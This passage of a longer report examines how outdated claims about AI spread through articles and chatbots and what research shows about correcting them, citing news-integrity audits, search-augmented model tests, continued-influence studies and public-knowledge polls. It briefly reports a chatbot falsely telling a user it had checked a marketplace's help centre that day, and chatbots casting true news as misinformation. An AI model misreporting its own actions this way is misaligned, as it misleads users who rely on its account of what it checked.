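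Archives reveal a policy change only if someone checks them. The Intercept and the Midas Project found their examples because they were already watching those companies. Few people compare versions of smaller AI developers' policies, so an edit to one could go unnoticed for years while articles go on describing the old rule.

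## Chatbots and AI search as carriers of old information

A growing number of people ask a chatbot about news, rules or test results instead of reading an article, so they may never see the article's date. The chatbot can give them an outdated answer from its training data, which ends at its knowledge cutoff, or it can search the web and repeat an old page as current. According to OpenAI's help page *Does ChatGPT tell the truth?*, users can tell which has happened because an answer from a web search cites its sources.

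### Answers from training data

On 3 January 2026 US forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. Hours later the magazine Wired asked several chatbots about it, and ChatGPT replied, "That didn't happen." Wired called such mistakes "expected behavior". The version of ChatGPT it used had a knowledge cutoff in September 2024. A model that relies only on text written up to then will probably deny the capture, because in that text Maduro is president and no American raid has taken place.

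CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (2026) disputes this. The Tow Center, a journalism research centre at Columbia University, put the same question to ChatGPT on 5 January and got the right answer because it searched the web this time. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the cutoff alone cannot explain the error. The Tow Center blames the automatic routing that determines whether to run a search based on a question's wording and context. Searches cost money and slow answers down, so companies don't run one for every question. They also don't disclose how the routing works.

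The evidence is a single question asked twice, with two days of worldwide coverage in between. It shows that the same product, with the same cutoff, can answer wrongly one time and correctly another, but not how often the routing fails. The AI search company Perplexity gave Wired a different explanation for its own wrong answer, saying that its system had flagged the question as "likely fraud", which can mean that it uses less computation on the reply.

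Perplexity's answer did include a date, accurately describing Maduro as president "as of late 2025", but it also suggested that reports of his capture probably came from misinformation. This gave anyone who had heard the true news a reason to distrust it. Someone who asks a chatbot about an AI result from last month could be misled in the same way.

Companies can reduce the problem by telling the model to admit its limits. Claude's published instructions, quoted in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), tell it to acknowledge that an answer may be outdated and to point the person to web search. This helps only if the model can identify which answers may have changed. *How often do Answers Change?* (Piryani, Mert and Jatowt, 2026) labelled 4,031 questions by how often their answers change, because models have difficulty determining this without an explicit signal.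 The answer to "Which AI model is best?", for example, has recently lasted about 53 days on average, though the question looks stable.

### Answers from old pages

In mid-2025 the BBC asked Microsoft's Copilot, "Should I be worried about the bird flu". Copilot searched, found a 2006 BBC article about a vaccine trial and wrote that a trial "is underway in Oxford". The article was on the right subject and came from a reputable publisher, so it was a reasonable search result. The mistake came when Copilot wrote its answer and described the 19-year-old trial in the present tense.

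*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) is a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC. In late May and early June 2025, journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 30 common questions in 14 languages. They used the free versions, which avoids the objection Google later raised against Full Fact, that it had tested outdated models most people don't use. The journalists then rated 2,709 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context, whether they separated opinion from fact, and whether they editorialized.

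The study found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sourcing problems were the most common (31%), followed by problems with accuracy (20%) and missing context (14%). Gemini had a significant problem in 76% of its answers, mostly because of its sourcing, but all four assistants had significant accuracy problems at similar rates, between 18% and 22%.

The EBU calls outdated information one of the most common accuracy issues. ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot all named Francis as the current pope more than a month after his death, and Copilot gave the date he died in the same answer. But the ratings don't show what share of the errors came from outdated facts, because the 20% figure for accuracy problems also includes invented details and misread sources. Comparing questions gives a rough indication. Not counting sourcing problems, 47% of answers about the Myanmar earthquake's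 death toll, which had kept rising, had a significant problem, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup.

The BBC had run a similar test about six months earlier. Among the BBC's own answers, the share with a significant problem fell from 51% to 37%, although the first test used paid versions of some assistants and the second used free ones. The share with accuracy problems fell from 31% to 25%, a drop that could be due to chance with samples of 362 and 237 answers.

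There seems to have been no second international round in 2026, so people still quote the 2025 figures, which are becoming outdated. At the time, ChatGPT ran on GPT-4o and Gemini on 2.5 Flash. In DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, the broadcaster's director general, Barbara Massing, discussed what would happen if "45 percent of all AI responses have issues". The figure covered only four free products answering news questions, with a request to use a particular broadcaster's sources where possible. The broadcasters also have an interest in the result, since they want more control over how AI companies use their work. That doesn't make the ratings wrong, but the journalists were judging products that compete with their employers.

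### Tests with conflicting pages

Newer models still make this kind of mistake. *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (Hu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 144 questions whose answers change over days or weeks. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did best, answering 48.6% correctly from training data alone and 70.1% with web search. These scores are weak evidence about ordinary use, because many of the questions come from a set that experts had made harder until the leading models failed.

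Hu and colleagues also tried to find out why the two best models made errors. They asked each model again, giving it only the pages that contained the answer. If the model succeeded, but failed when they put the other search results back, they attributed the error to distraction. Distraction was the main cause of errors. The search had often found the right page, but the model followed a conflicting one.

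Another test kept the set of documents fixed and varied its contents. The table shows the results for GPT-5.4 mini, a smaller model.

| Documents supplied | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Only pages with the answer | 70.8% |
| Plus outdated pages | 64.6% |
| Plus outdated pages and pages on a similar question | 55.6% |
| Plus old pages with new dates and pages with false details | 43.1% |
| The same, with web addresses hidden | 34.0% |

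Outdated pages lowered scores by only about six points when they carried their real dates, because a model can pick the newest page. Scores fell much further when Hu and colleagues added old pages with new publication dates, as happens when a website republishes the bottle-of-water claim. They added false pages at the same time, so the test doesn't show how much each change contributed. Hu and colleagues also found errors in the answer keys of the original question sets, and 76% of those errors arose because the correct answer had changed.

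A date unrelated to a page's content can also mislead a model. In *Collection-Date Assignment Redirects Answers in Temporal QA*, Oh, Jwa and colleagues (2026) gave models two versions of the same Wikipedia page, each showing when it was written and when a crawler had supposedly collected it. One pair listed the ice hockey player Jordan Harris with the Columbus Blue Jackets in August 2024 and with the Boston Bruins in July 2025. Models were asked which team he played for on 16 July 2025. Oh and colleagues swapped only the two collection dates, 16 and 17 July, so that the older version's collection date matched the date in the question.

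Across 595 pages, this swap lowered accuracy by 38 to 51 percentage points in five openly available models. Qwen2.5-72B's accuracy fell from 77.1% to 28.3%. In a smaller run, most of the loss remained even when the models were told to ignore collection dates. But the swap had little effect on GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, or on the open models when both dates were far from the one in the question. Some search tools record when they fetched a page, which could make an old article look new. Oh and colleagues did not measure how often such dates reach a chatbot.

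### What chatbots say about AI

Questions about AI are especially hard to answer from training data. A company collects the data before it releases the model, so the data contain little about that model and nothing about its successors. The ChatGPT version that Wired used had training data about 15 months old. With top scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index rising 14 points a year, the best AI those data could have covered was some 17 points behind the best one available. The data could not have covered FrontierMath, because Epoch AI introduced the benchmark in November 2024.

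A chatbot's training data may also be older, on average, than its cutoff suggests. A researcher who recorded her own use of a chatbot for *Conversations over Clicks* (2025) found that its answers mostly contained information from 2019 to 2021, although the model's cutoff was December 2023. When asked, the chatbot gave its cutoff as December 2022. This was one person's experience with one model, but it is a reason not to rely on what a chatbot says about how current it is.

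People also may not know which model they are talking to. In April 2026 the programmer Simon Willison pointed out that ChatGPT's voice mode ran on a much older and weaker model than many users assumed. Willison (2026) based this partly on the voice mode's own answer that its knowledge cutoff was April 2024, so the exact cutoff date is uncertain.

Researchers have found that models describe their own abilities poorly. In a Carnegie Mellon University study of four models, Gemini scored worst but rated its own performance highest, according to Neuroscience News' *AI Chatbots Overestimate Themselves, and Don't Realize It*. *Safety Nudges* (2026) describes a chatbot that gave someone a marketplace's seller fees. When the person asked whether the fees were current, the chatbot said it had checked the marketplace's help centre that day, although it had no way to do so.

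*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found that models described their own behaviour consistently, but the descriptions were much alike across models, and each predicted other models' behaviour nearly as well as the model's own. This fits with models having learned a general picture of AI assistants from text about them, in which case the picture would be only as recent as that text. The researchers also trained four models on records of their own behaviour, which helped on the kinds of question covered in training. But training changes a model, so each one learned a description of its earlier version.

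No published tests seem to cover what chatbots say about newer models or the policies of the companies that made them. Researchers could easily run a small test by asking each chatbot, with search on and off, what the top score on FrontierMath Tier 4 is, when the EU's high-risk rules start, and whether Anthropic still promises to pause training if its safety measures fall behind. All three answers changed between late 2025 and late 2026, so researchers could tell whether a wrong answer was outdated or made up.

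### Optimism about human-level AI

On 28 September 2026 the psychology news site PsyPost ran a headline saying that readers' AI assistants were far more hopeful about AI than the readers themselves (Dolan, 2026, *Your AI assistant is much more optimistic about the future of AI*). The summary on the page mentions GPT-4, a model from March 2023. *Towards New Benchmark for AI Alignment & Sentiment Analysis* (Bojić, Seychell and Čabarkapa, 2025), the study behind the article, tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Google's Bard, Llama 2, Mistral 7B, Mixtral and PPLX-70B between 29 December 2023 and 1 January 2024. The tests were nearly 33 months old when the headline appeared, and Google had long since dropped the name Bard.

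Part of the delay came from the publication process. *Toward a Benchmark of How AI Values Diverge From Human Values* (2026), an author's account of what appears to be the same paper, describes a rejection in July 2024, a new submission that December and publication in April 2026.

Bojić and colleagues put 39 survey questions about human-level AI directly to the models, without asking them to simulate human respondents. On a scale from 1 (negative) to 5 (positive), the models averaged 3.77 and the people 2.97. The people were 337 volunteers, mostly from Serbia, in three groups. Two groups came from university networks and one from a community of futurists, so they don't represent the public. The gap between GPT-4 (4.12) and Bard (3.32) was as large as the gap between the average model and the average person.

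The finding was fair for seven models at the end of 2023, but it may or may not hold for the assistants that PsyPost's readers use. Newer models could be just as optimistic, since companies still train them on similar text. The suggestion that this optimism could shift public opinion is a guess, because the study did not measure whether talking to a chatbot changed anyone's view.

### Old claims in a loop

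These findings suggest a possible loop. Someone publishes a claim about AI, a model learns it or finds it through search, a chatbot repeats it after it has become outdated, and a writer who relied on the chatbot publishes it again. Later models learn from the new copy, which has a recent date.

The evidence is stronger for some steps of this cycle than for others. Old claims about AI stay online and reappear in new articles, as with the bottle of water and the 95% figure. The EBU study and the tests by Hu and colleagues show that chatbots repeat information from outdated pages. It is plausible that models learn their picture of AI from older text about it, and *Strangers to Themselves* supports this indirectly. The remaining steps, in which a chatbot's outdated answer gets into print and then into another model's training data, are conjecture. Nobody seems to have traced a claim about AI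 through the whole cycle.

A rough calculation shows when such a loop would matter. Suppose that a share c of all quotations comes by way of a chatbot, which adds d months to the age of the claim it repeats, and that the rest have an average age of A₀. Once this has gone on long enough for the average age A to settle:

A = (1 − c)A₀ + c(A + d), so A = A₀ + cd / (1 − c)

In the earlier example, claims have a half-life of 12 months and an average age of 18 months, and 51% of quotations are stale. If chatbots supply a fifth of quotations and add 12 months to a claim's age each time, the average age rises to 21 months and the stale share to about 55%. If they supply half, the figures rise to 30 months and 63%. The inputs are invented, and the calculation assumes that a claim's age does not affect whether a chatbot repeats it. The result suggests that the loop would make a modest difference until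 chatbots supplied a large share of quotations.

Web search could also reverse the loop. If a chatbot replaced an old figure with a newer one, d would be negative and the stale share would fall. Something similar happened when chatbots corrected themselves by citing Full Fact's articles.

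## What corrections change and what they leave in place

When a chatbot finds a newer page, it can give the new answer and leave out the old one. People find this harder because they still remember an old claim after learning it is wrong, and the memory can keep affecting how they think about the subject.

Psychologists and political scientists have studied corrections for decades, but almost always with claims that were false from the start. Stale claims need a different message, because they were once true and no longer are. An outlet that reported the 5% score on FrontierMath's Tier 4 in July 2025, for example, has nothing to retract. No published experiment seems to have tested how people respond to updates of claims about AI, so the evidence has to come from research on other subjects, some of which fits stale claims much better than the rest.

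### The warehouse fire

Many studies of corrected information adapt a 1994 experiment by the psychologists Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert. *I know It's false, but I keep thinking as if it were* (Laurent, Kosinski and Rusinek, 2023) describes the experiment. American students read a series of short messages about a warehouse fire. One message suggested that someone had carelessly stored flammable materials in a closet where the wiring had short-circuited. A later correction said the closet had been empty. A control group learned from the start that the closet was empty.

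Both groups remembered the story about equally well. But when they explained the fire, the students who had read about the flammable materials referred to them far more often, even though they had also read the correction. Psychologists call this the continued influence effect. The groups differed by about one and a half standard deviations (d = 1.521), which is very large for a psychology experiment.

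Laurent and colleagues repeated the experiment online with 44 French speakers. Each person answered six questions about the fire, dividing ten points among four possible answers each time. People who had read the false message and its correction gave 21.7 of their 60 points to answers involving the flammable materials, compared with 15.8 in the control group. The effect (d = 0.688) was less than half the size of the original, and because the sample was so small, its confidence interval runs from 0.08 to 1.29. A computerised version from 2019 found no difference between the groups, but its control group read a message saying that the paint and gas were not there, which may have led people to think of them.

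Johnson and Seifert (1993) tried to find out why corrected information has this influence in an earlier conference paper, *Correcting Causal Explanations in Memory*. People might use the information because they read it recently and it comes to mind easily, or because the story makes no sense without it. To separate these explanations, Johnson and Seifert gave some students a version in which a shop across the street sold the paint and gas. Most of these students (80%) could say what the shop sold when asked, but they made only 1.13 inferences about flammable materials on average. Students who read that the materials were in the closet averaged 3.88, and those who also read the correction averaged 3.40, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

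A second experiment, with 81 students, tested whether a better explanation would help.

| What students read | Inferences about flammable materials |
|---|---|
| Paint and gas in the closet, no correction | 4.32 |
| The same, then "the closet was empty" | 4.14 |
| The same, then "the closet was empty" and signs of arson | 2.60 |
| Signs of arson, no mention of paint and gas | 2.10 |

The plain correction barely reduced the influence of the original claim, even though 95% of the students who read it remembered it afterwards. Adding another cause, arson, removed about three-quarters of that influence, but students who had read about the arson still mentioned the paint and gas about as often as the others. Warnings also help only partly. According to *Explicit warnings reduce but do not eliminate the continued influence of misinformation* (2010), a detailed warning about the effect beforehand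 made people rely less on outdated information, and a general reminder that the media don't always check facts helped less.

An update to an AI claim has an advantage here because it comes with a replacement, such as "the best score is now 97.6%" in place of the old 5%. But people may keep the conclusions they drew from the old figure. Someone who took the 5% as proof that language models can only repeat their training data could accept the new score and keep the theory, perhaps by deciding that the model must have seen the problems before. An update would then need to address the theory as well.

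The warehouse experiments also make the effect look larger than it usually is. *A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation* (Walter and Tukachinsky, 2020) combined 32 studies with 6,527 participants and found that corrections did not entirely remove the effect of misinformation. The average remaining effect was small (r = −0.05, or a d of about 0.1) and barely statistically significant (p = 0.045).

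Walter and Tukachinsky report that corrections are less effective when people attribute the misinformation to a credible source, when they have met it several times, and when the correction is delayed. Outdated AI claims often meet all three conditions, because they come from researchers or major newspapers, they have circulated for months, and nobody can correct them before they become outdated. Johnson and Seifert found in their 1994 experiments that an immediate correction worked no better than a later one, but their students read the claim and the correction within a single short account, so the result is a poor guide to a delay of a year or two.

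### Facts that used to be true

Research on how people read stories relates more closely to the problem of outdated facts. In a typical experiment, readers learn that a character called Mary is a vegetarian, and they slow down when she later orders a cheeseburger. In a 1998 study by the psychologist Edward O'Brien and colleagues, readers first learned that the old description of a character no longer applied. They still had difficulty with the later sentence, even though it was now consistent with the story. O'Brien proposed that a sentence automatically calls up related information from memory, whether or not it is still current.

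Rolf Zwaan and Carol Madden disputed this in 2004. They argued that flaws in the stories could explain the result, and after they removed them, their own results suggested that readers rely on the current situation. The disagreement led to further experiments.

Even if O'Brien is right, a reader can hesitate over a sentence without believing anything false, and may still know that Mary now eats meat. Similarly, someone who has heard about GPT-6 Astra might still think of the 5% figure whenever AI and maths come up. That does little harm while they remember which number is newer, but it could do more once they have forgotten the dates.

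Repetition also gives old claims an advantage. In 1977 Lynn Hasher, David Goldstein and Thomas Toppino asked college students, in three sessions two weeks apart, to rate how sure they were that each of 60 plausible statements was true. Twenty of the statements appeared in every session, and the rest were new each time. On a seven-point scale, the average rating of the repeated statements rose from 4.2 to 4.6 and then 4.7, while ratings of the others barely moved. In a review of the research, *Why “backfire effects” do not explain the durability of political misperceptions*, Nyhan (2021) notes that this "illusory truth effect" also applies to news headlines, which people rate as more accurate if they have seen them before.

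Someone who learns that the bottle-of-water figure is outdated has probably heard the figure many times and the update only once. Repeating the update should help, since repetition makes true statements more believable too.

### Corrections usually work when people see them

Direct tests of fact-checks are more encouraging. Ethan Porter and Thomas Wood ran simultaneous experiments in Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and the United Kingdom, using 22 fact-checks. Two of the false claims, one that salt water kills Covid-19 and one about "global cooling", appeared in all four countries, according to the Institute for Data, Democracy and Politics' *Is there something WEIRD about fact-checking?*. The fact-checks reduced belief in the false claims by at least 0.59 points on a five-point scale, while seeing the misinformation had raised it by less than 0.07.

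Most of the effects lasted more than two weeks. Full Fact, which helped to devise the study and supplied some of the fact-checks, had an interest in the result, but its *Fact checking works* (2021) says the team had decided to write up the findings whatever they were.

These results are hard to reconcile with the popular belief in a "backfire effect", in which corrections make people hold on to false claims more firmly. Brendan Nyhan's own work with Jason Reifler made the idea famous. In 2005 and 2006 they ran five experiments in which undergraduates at a Catholic university in the American Midwest read mock news articles, some of which included a correction. The correction strengthened the false belief among people inclined to accept it in two of the experiments, but not in the other three.

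Nyhan describes how journalists and others turned this finding into a general rule that corrections don't work. Later researchers, including Nyhan and Reifler, looked for a backfire effect in many more experiments and hardly ever found one. *Does fact-checking COVID-19 fake news on social media correct readers' false beliefs?*, a recent study of Chinese university students, also found none.

The claim that corrections backfire is therefore itself partly outdated. The cautious version, that a correction can sometimes backfire, was fair when the paper came out in 2010 but has since lost most of its support. The broad version was a generalization about people based on two experiments with students at one university, much as claims about AI as a whole are generalizations based on particular models.

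Political fact-checks have a modest effect on average, which the meta-analysis *Fact-Checking* (2020) estimated at d = 0.29. The effect was weaker when a fact-check refuted only part of a claim, which is often all an update can do, and when it conflicted with people's existing beliefs and ideology.

Researchers still disagree about whether corrections work for misinformation about science. Man-pui Sally Chan and Dolores Albarracin concluded from a large meta-analysis that attempts to correct it fail on average. Butler and colleagues replied that such corrections are effective, and Chan and Albarracin (2025) responded in *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation*. Their analysis pooled several kinds of study, including work on debunking, belief updating and the continued influence effect, which don't all test the same thing. Comparing corrected people with people who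 saw only the falsehood tests whether a correction helps, while comparing them with people who never saw it tests whether the correction fully undoes the falsehood's effect, a much harder standard to meet.

### How long corrections last and whom they reach

A larger problem is that the effects fade. During the pandemic, political scientists surveyed the same people in the United States and Great Britain several times. In the second survey, a random half read four fact-checks of false claims, such as the claim that antibiotics treat the coronavirus or that China created it as a weapon. The other half read unrelated articles. The fact-checks reduced the perceived accuracy of the false claims by about 30% in the United States and 45% in Britain.

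By the next survey, about five weeks later in the United States and eight in Britain, the researchers could no longer detect a difference. The American data rule out a remaining effect greater than about a quarter of the original, and the British data one greater than about a third. Some people read the same fact-checks again in the third survey, but this did not strengthen the effect. The effects Porter and Wood found lasted at least two weeks, so the two sets of findings are compatible if corrections fade over a month or two. Constant news about the virus may also have made these particular corrections fade faster.

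Two statements in the pandemic surveys changed status during the research. One of them, "There is currently a vaccine proven to prevent the new coronavirus," was false in the early American surveys and true by the last one, so the researchers left it out of their analysis. That was sensible, but tracking responses to it would have shown how people update their beliefs when a fact changes.

The other claim was that China was covering up a leak from a laboratory. Most experts rejected the leak theory when the researchers designed the surveys, but it later became an open question. None of the fact-checks mentioned this claim, but they still lowered belief in it, by about 0.3 points on a four-point scale in the first American test. The researchers think this happened because it resembled the claim about a weapon. A correction can therefore lower belief in a related claim that later turns out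 to be unsettled, and a fact-check of an AI claim could do the same.

The same fading happens with real events. After Barack Obama released his long-form birth certificate in April 2011, more Americans accepted that he was born in the United States. Nyhan notes that by 2012 acceptance had fallen back to its earlier level. This was partly because political allies kept repeating the false claim.

Many people never see a correction. In the weeks before the 2016 US election, only 3% of Americans who read a fact-checked article from an untrustworthy website also read the fact-check, according to research that Nyhan cites. In *Inattention and Differential Exposure*, Lavigne, Fogarty and colleagues found a similar pattern for claims of fraud in the 2020 election. They combined surveys with records of the web pages participants visited, but not the text of social media posts. More than 80% of the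 articles about fraud that participants opened questioned the claims, so accurate information was easy to find. But only about half of the participants opened any article on the subject, and 9% of Biden supporters and 4% of Trump supporters opened a fact-check. One per cent of participants accounted for 64% of fact-check views.

Lavigne and colleagues also ran an experiment in which a shortened fact-check from the Associated Press reduced belief in false claims about fraud, including among Trump supporters. Outside the experiment, Trump supporters who read an article sceptical of the claims were twice as likely as Biden supporters to read, within the following week, an article that did not question them (34% against 17%).

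Reach and duration multiply:

change in average belief = share who see the correction × effect on those people × share of the effect that lasts

Suppose that a correction lowers the share of believers by 44 percentage points among those who see it, about as much as the strongest correction in the experiment described below. If 3% of the original audience see it, belief in that audience falls by 1.3 points. If only a quarter of the effect lasts, the fall is 0.3 points. If half the audience saw the correction, the fall would be 5.5 points, even after the same fading. The inputs come from different studies on different subjects, so the result is only illustrative, but it suggests that an outlet would gain more by showing an update to more people than by improving its wording.

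Routine news can counter outdated claims about AI more easily than it can counter election rumours, because new AI records are reported as news. A reader can learn from an ordinary story about GPT-6 Astra that models have improved, without seeing a correction. It is unclear how often readers connect such a story to the old claim they remember, especially when the story doesn't mention that claim.

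### What a retraction costs the outlet

Publishers also have a reason to avoid corrections. Freitag, Gochee and colleagues (2023), in *The Corrections Dilemma*, showed 2,862 Americans a simulated Twitter feed. It included a post from the Canadian broadcaster CBC about a man who had supposedly left Toronto to become an executioner for ISIS. The story was based on a real one that both the CBC and The New York Times later retracted. Participants then saw a second feed with a retraction by the CBC, a post by someone else questioning the story, both or neither, depending on their group.

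| Second feed | Belief accuracy | Trust in the CBC |
|---|---|---|
| Retraction by the CBC | +0.86 | −0.11 |
| Post questioning the story | +0.16 | −0.06 |
| Both, retraction first | +0.68 | −0.17 |
| Both, questioning post first | +0.57 | −0.14 |

Both outcomes use four-point scales, and the figures are differences from people who saw neither message. Without a correction, 63.3% of people thought the story was accurate, compared with 53.2% after the outsider's questioning post and 19.0% after the retraction. So the outlet that made the mistake was by far the best placed to correct it, but it lost some trust by doing so, which Freitag and colleagues call the corrections dilemma. The loss was small next to the gain in accuracy. The comparison between the two messages isn't entirely fair, since the outsider's post only asked why the outlets had trusted such a source, while the CBC admitted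 that its reporting had fallen short.

People may also trust a news outlet less when it corrects someone else's claim. *Studying the downstream effects of fact-checking* reports two experiments in Chile with 1,472 people, in which political fact-checks improved accuracy but lowered trust in the news, especially when they debunked claims that people wanted to believe. PsyPost's *People trust journalists less when they debunk misinformation* covers research in which participants trusted journalists who corrected a claim less than those who confirmed one. That research tested only claims that participants already found plausible, and people also find most outdated claims about AI plausible.

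Nobody seems to have measured whether an update reduces trust as much as a retraction does. It might reduce trust less, because the outlet can stand by its original story. But an outlet that made no mistake may see no reason to publish an update, and the old article stays as it was, like Fortune's on ChatGPT's water use. *Explain Yourself* (de Vos, Iordanou and Chinn, 2026) examines how corrections to science and technology stories affect trust, and whether explaining the value of corrections makes a difference. It is the closest research to AI news, but it covers errors in the stories rather than facts that changed after publication.

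Common ways of fighting misinformation can also make people doubt true claims, as *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* found in experiments with about 6,100 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. A campaign telling people that most of what they read about AI is out of date could easily have the same effect and make them doubt current results too.

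### Updating a claim about AI

A good update of the FrontierMath claim could read: "In September 2026 the best AI solved 97.6% of the problems in FrontierMath's Tier 4. The 5% that people still quote was right in July 2025, and developers have since released several generations of stronger models." The table shows how much evidence there is for each part.

| Part of the update | Evidence |
|---|---|
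| The new fact, placed first | Tested with false claims. People engage more with posts that state the accurate fact than with posts that refute the false one. |
| The old claim, mentioned once | Partly tested. Mentioning a false claim in order to correct it rarely backfires, but repetition makes a claim feel truer. |
| The date when the old claim was right | Untested. |
| What changed | Tested with the causes of events, as in the warehouse fire, but not with facts that changed over time. |

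The evidence for putting the new fact first comes from *Framing fact-checks as a “confirmation” increases engagement with corrections of misinformation*, a study in four countries. It concerns engagement on social media, but people can share a post without changing their minds.

Saying when an outdated claim was right turns a retraction into an update, but nobody has tested how this affects readers. The date might help people see the claim as something that used to be true, and it avoids accusing the original source of a mistake. It might also weaken the correction, because readers who see the words "was right" could take them as support for the old claim.

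Claims that are only partly out of date will be harder to update. To correct "the EU AI Act is now in force", a writer has to explain that most of the rules apply but the high-risk duties don't yet. Fact-checks have been weakest when, as here, they refute only part of a claim.

Researchers could test this inexpensively by showing people an old article about AI and then, at random, a retraction, an update with the date, an update without it, or nothing. They would need to measure beliefs and trust in the outlet immediately and again a month or two later. They would also need to ask people both what the latest score is and what they think AI will be able to do next year, because someone who gives the right score but still reasons from the old one would be showing the continued influence effect.

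## What the public believes about AI and how far stale claims explain it

Surveys of public opinion about AI mix what people know about current systems, what they expect of future ones, and how they feel about AI. These can change independently. For example, someone can learn that the best AI now solves 97.6% of FrontierMath's Tier 4 and still expect little from AI, or fear it. Only knowledge of current AI can be out of date in the strict sense, because nobody can check a forecast for 2030 yet and a feeling isn't true or false. Stale claims could still affect forecasts and feelings if people base them on outdated facts.

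In *We're living in an AI twilight zone*, the Axios columnists VandeHei and Allen (2026) called AI "simultaneously underwhelming in daily use and terrifying in its trajectory". A reader who agrees has a low opinion of current AI, expects the next models to be more capable, and dislikes that prospect. A poll with one general question about AI would miss most of that.

### What people know about current AI

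Few polls ask factual questions about AI. In August 2025 the Searchlight Institute, a Washington think tank, and the polling firm Tavern Research gave 2,301 American adults a short multiple-choice quiz about chatbots and published the data. Mishra analysed the answers in *How do people think AI works?* (2026).

| Question | Correct answer | Chose it | Most common wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| What do chatbots do? | Write and answer questions with text | 86% | Play video games, or control robots (5% each) |
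| How does AI learn to write? | It read huge amounts of text | 39% | Programmers wrote rules (33%) |
| What happens when you ask a question? | It guesses the next words from learned patterns | 28% | It looks up the exact answer in a database (45%) |
| What is a hallucination? | The AI makes something up | 51% | It creates images in its mind (21%) |

Most of these errors are not stale claims, because ChatGPT and its competitors never worked from rules or a table of answers. Older software did, and many customer-service bots still follow a script. In the poll, 21% of people thought chatbots answer from prewritten responses. Some of them may have applied an accurate picture of an older technology to a new one, but the quiz can't show how many.

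The database answer is also hard to mark right or wrong, because a chatbot that searches the web does look things up before it writes. Some of the 45% may have been describing that feature in the wrong words.

Frequent users were more likely than non-users to know how AI learns to write. But only 27% of regular users knew what happens when they ask a chatbot a question, about the same as in the whole sample. Non-users did slightly better than users on the topic of hallucinations (52% against 49%), but the gap is too small to mean much. Mishra worries that people who think a chatbot retrieves verified facts will trust it too much. If Mishra is right, these misunderstandings make AI look more reliable than it is, and correcting them would lower people's opinion of chatbots.

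A second poll tested knowledge of what AI can do. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) describes a survey of 2,000 American adults for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for tighter control of advanced AI. Between 29 September and 5 October 2025, people said whether AI already had each ability on a list, would have it within some number of years, or never would. The pollsters marked 16 answers. Of those surveyed, 24% got 12 or more right, 61% got 8 to 11, and 15% got 7 or fewer.

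Many people knew that AI can recommend films and translate correctly. Just under half accurately judged its ability to deceive humans, and even fewer accurately judged its ability to act to avoid being shut down. People were least often right where the true answer was more alarming.

The answer key will also go out of date. The pollsters marked people correct if they said AI couldn't run a successful company. That was fair in autumn 2025, but anyone who reuses the test needs to check that item again.

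Neither poll included questions about how much water a prompt uses, what the best models score on a hard test or which laws apply to AI. Without such questions, nobody can tell how many people believe the bottle-of-water claim or the 95% failure rate. Counts of articles and posts can't measure belief, because they include people who share a claim they doubt and miss those who believe it but never share it.

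### First-hand impressions of older models

People also learn about AI by trying it, and what they learn goes out of date, as test results do. Someone who tried a chatbot once in 2024 has good evidence about a 2024 model, but that evidence may not apply to newer ones.

In a December 2023 post quoted by Willison (2023), Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor who writes about AI, reported that almost everyone in his audiences had used the free version of ChatGPT but almost nobody had used GPT-4, which OpenAI reserved for paying users. The free version ran on GPT-3.5, which was about a year of progress behind GPT-4. Mollick thought that offering only the "bad" AI for free explained why most people were unimpressed by a technology that amazed a minority. However, a show of hands at talks is weak evidence about the public, and OpenAI has changed what free users get several times since.

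Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, made a newer version of the argument in April 2026. According to The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions*, he sees two groups who talk past each other. One tried the free ChatGPT or its voice mode and formed an opinion from its silly mistakes. The other uses the latest models, then GPT-5.4 Thinking and Claude Opus 4.6, for professional programming, maths and research, in tools that let the model work on its own for an hour or more.

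Only part of this gap comes from old models. Karpathy also argues that AI has improved fastest where a computer can check the result. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task and receives a signal for success or failure, and training makes successful behaviour more likely. Code is easy to check because a computer can run tests on it. Nobody has an equally clear test for a good letter or good advice, so progress there has been slower and harder to measure.

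Trying a newer model may do more to correct an outdated belief than one drawn from narrow use. A person who remembers a bad answer from an old free model holds an outdated belief, and an hour with a current model might change it. A person who uses the newest model to plan dinners may see little improvement over last year's, and is right about that use. They go wrong only if they conclude from it that AI in general has stalled. Programmers can make the opposite mistake when they assume that every job will change as fast as theirs.

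Nobody seems to have counted how many people have used a frontier model. Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026 for *Americans and AI 2026* (2026). About half (49%) said they use chatbots, and 24% use them every day. ChatGPT was used by 44% of adults, ahead of Gemini (24%), Copilot (17%) and Claude (6%). Pew asked about brands, and one brand can include models more than a year of progress apart.

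Other surveys disagree even about the number of users. In May, *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) put the share of adults who had used a language model in the past week at 65%, well above Pew's figure for people who ever use chatbots. Three months of growth is unlikely to explain the whole gap. Rainie and Anderson present their results as those of US adults, but the notes to their charts describe a survey of "U.S. adult LLM users". A sample with too many users would raise the figure.

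The Searchlight poll comes closest to measuring the size of Karpathy's first group. In August 2025, 42% of adults had never used a chatbot and about 30% used one at least sometimes, which leaves roughly 28% who had probably tried one but rarely went back. Some of them must have formed their opinion on a model that no longer exists. That 28% is only a rough upper limit, since others may have tried a strong model and found no use for it. It also leaves out people who use a weak model every day.

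Many Americans may see AI most often in the summaries at the top of search results, rather than in a chatbot. Pew found that 60% read these summaries, and readers don't choose which model writes them.

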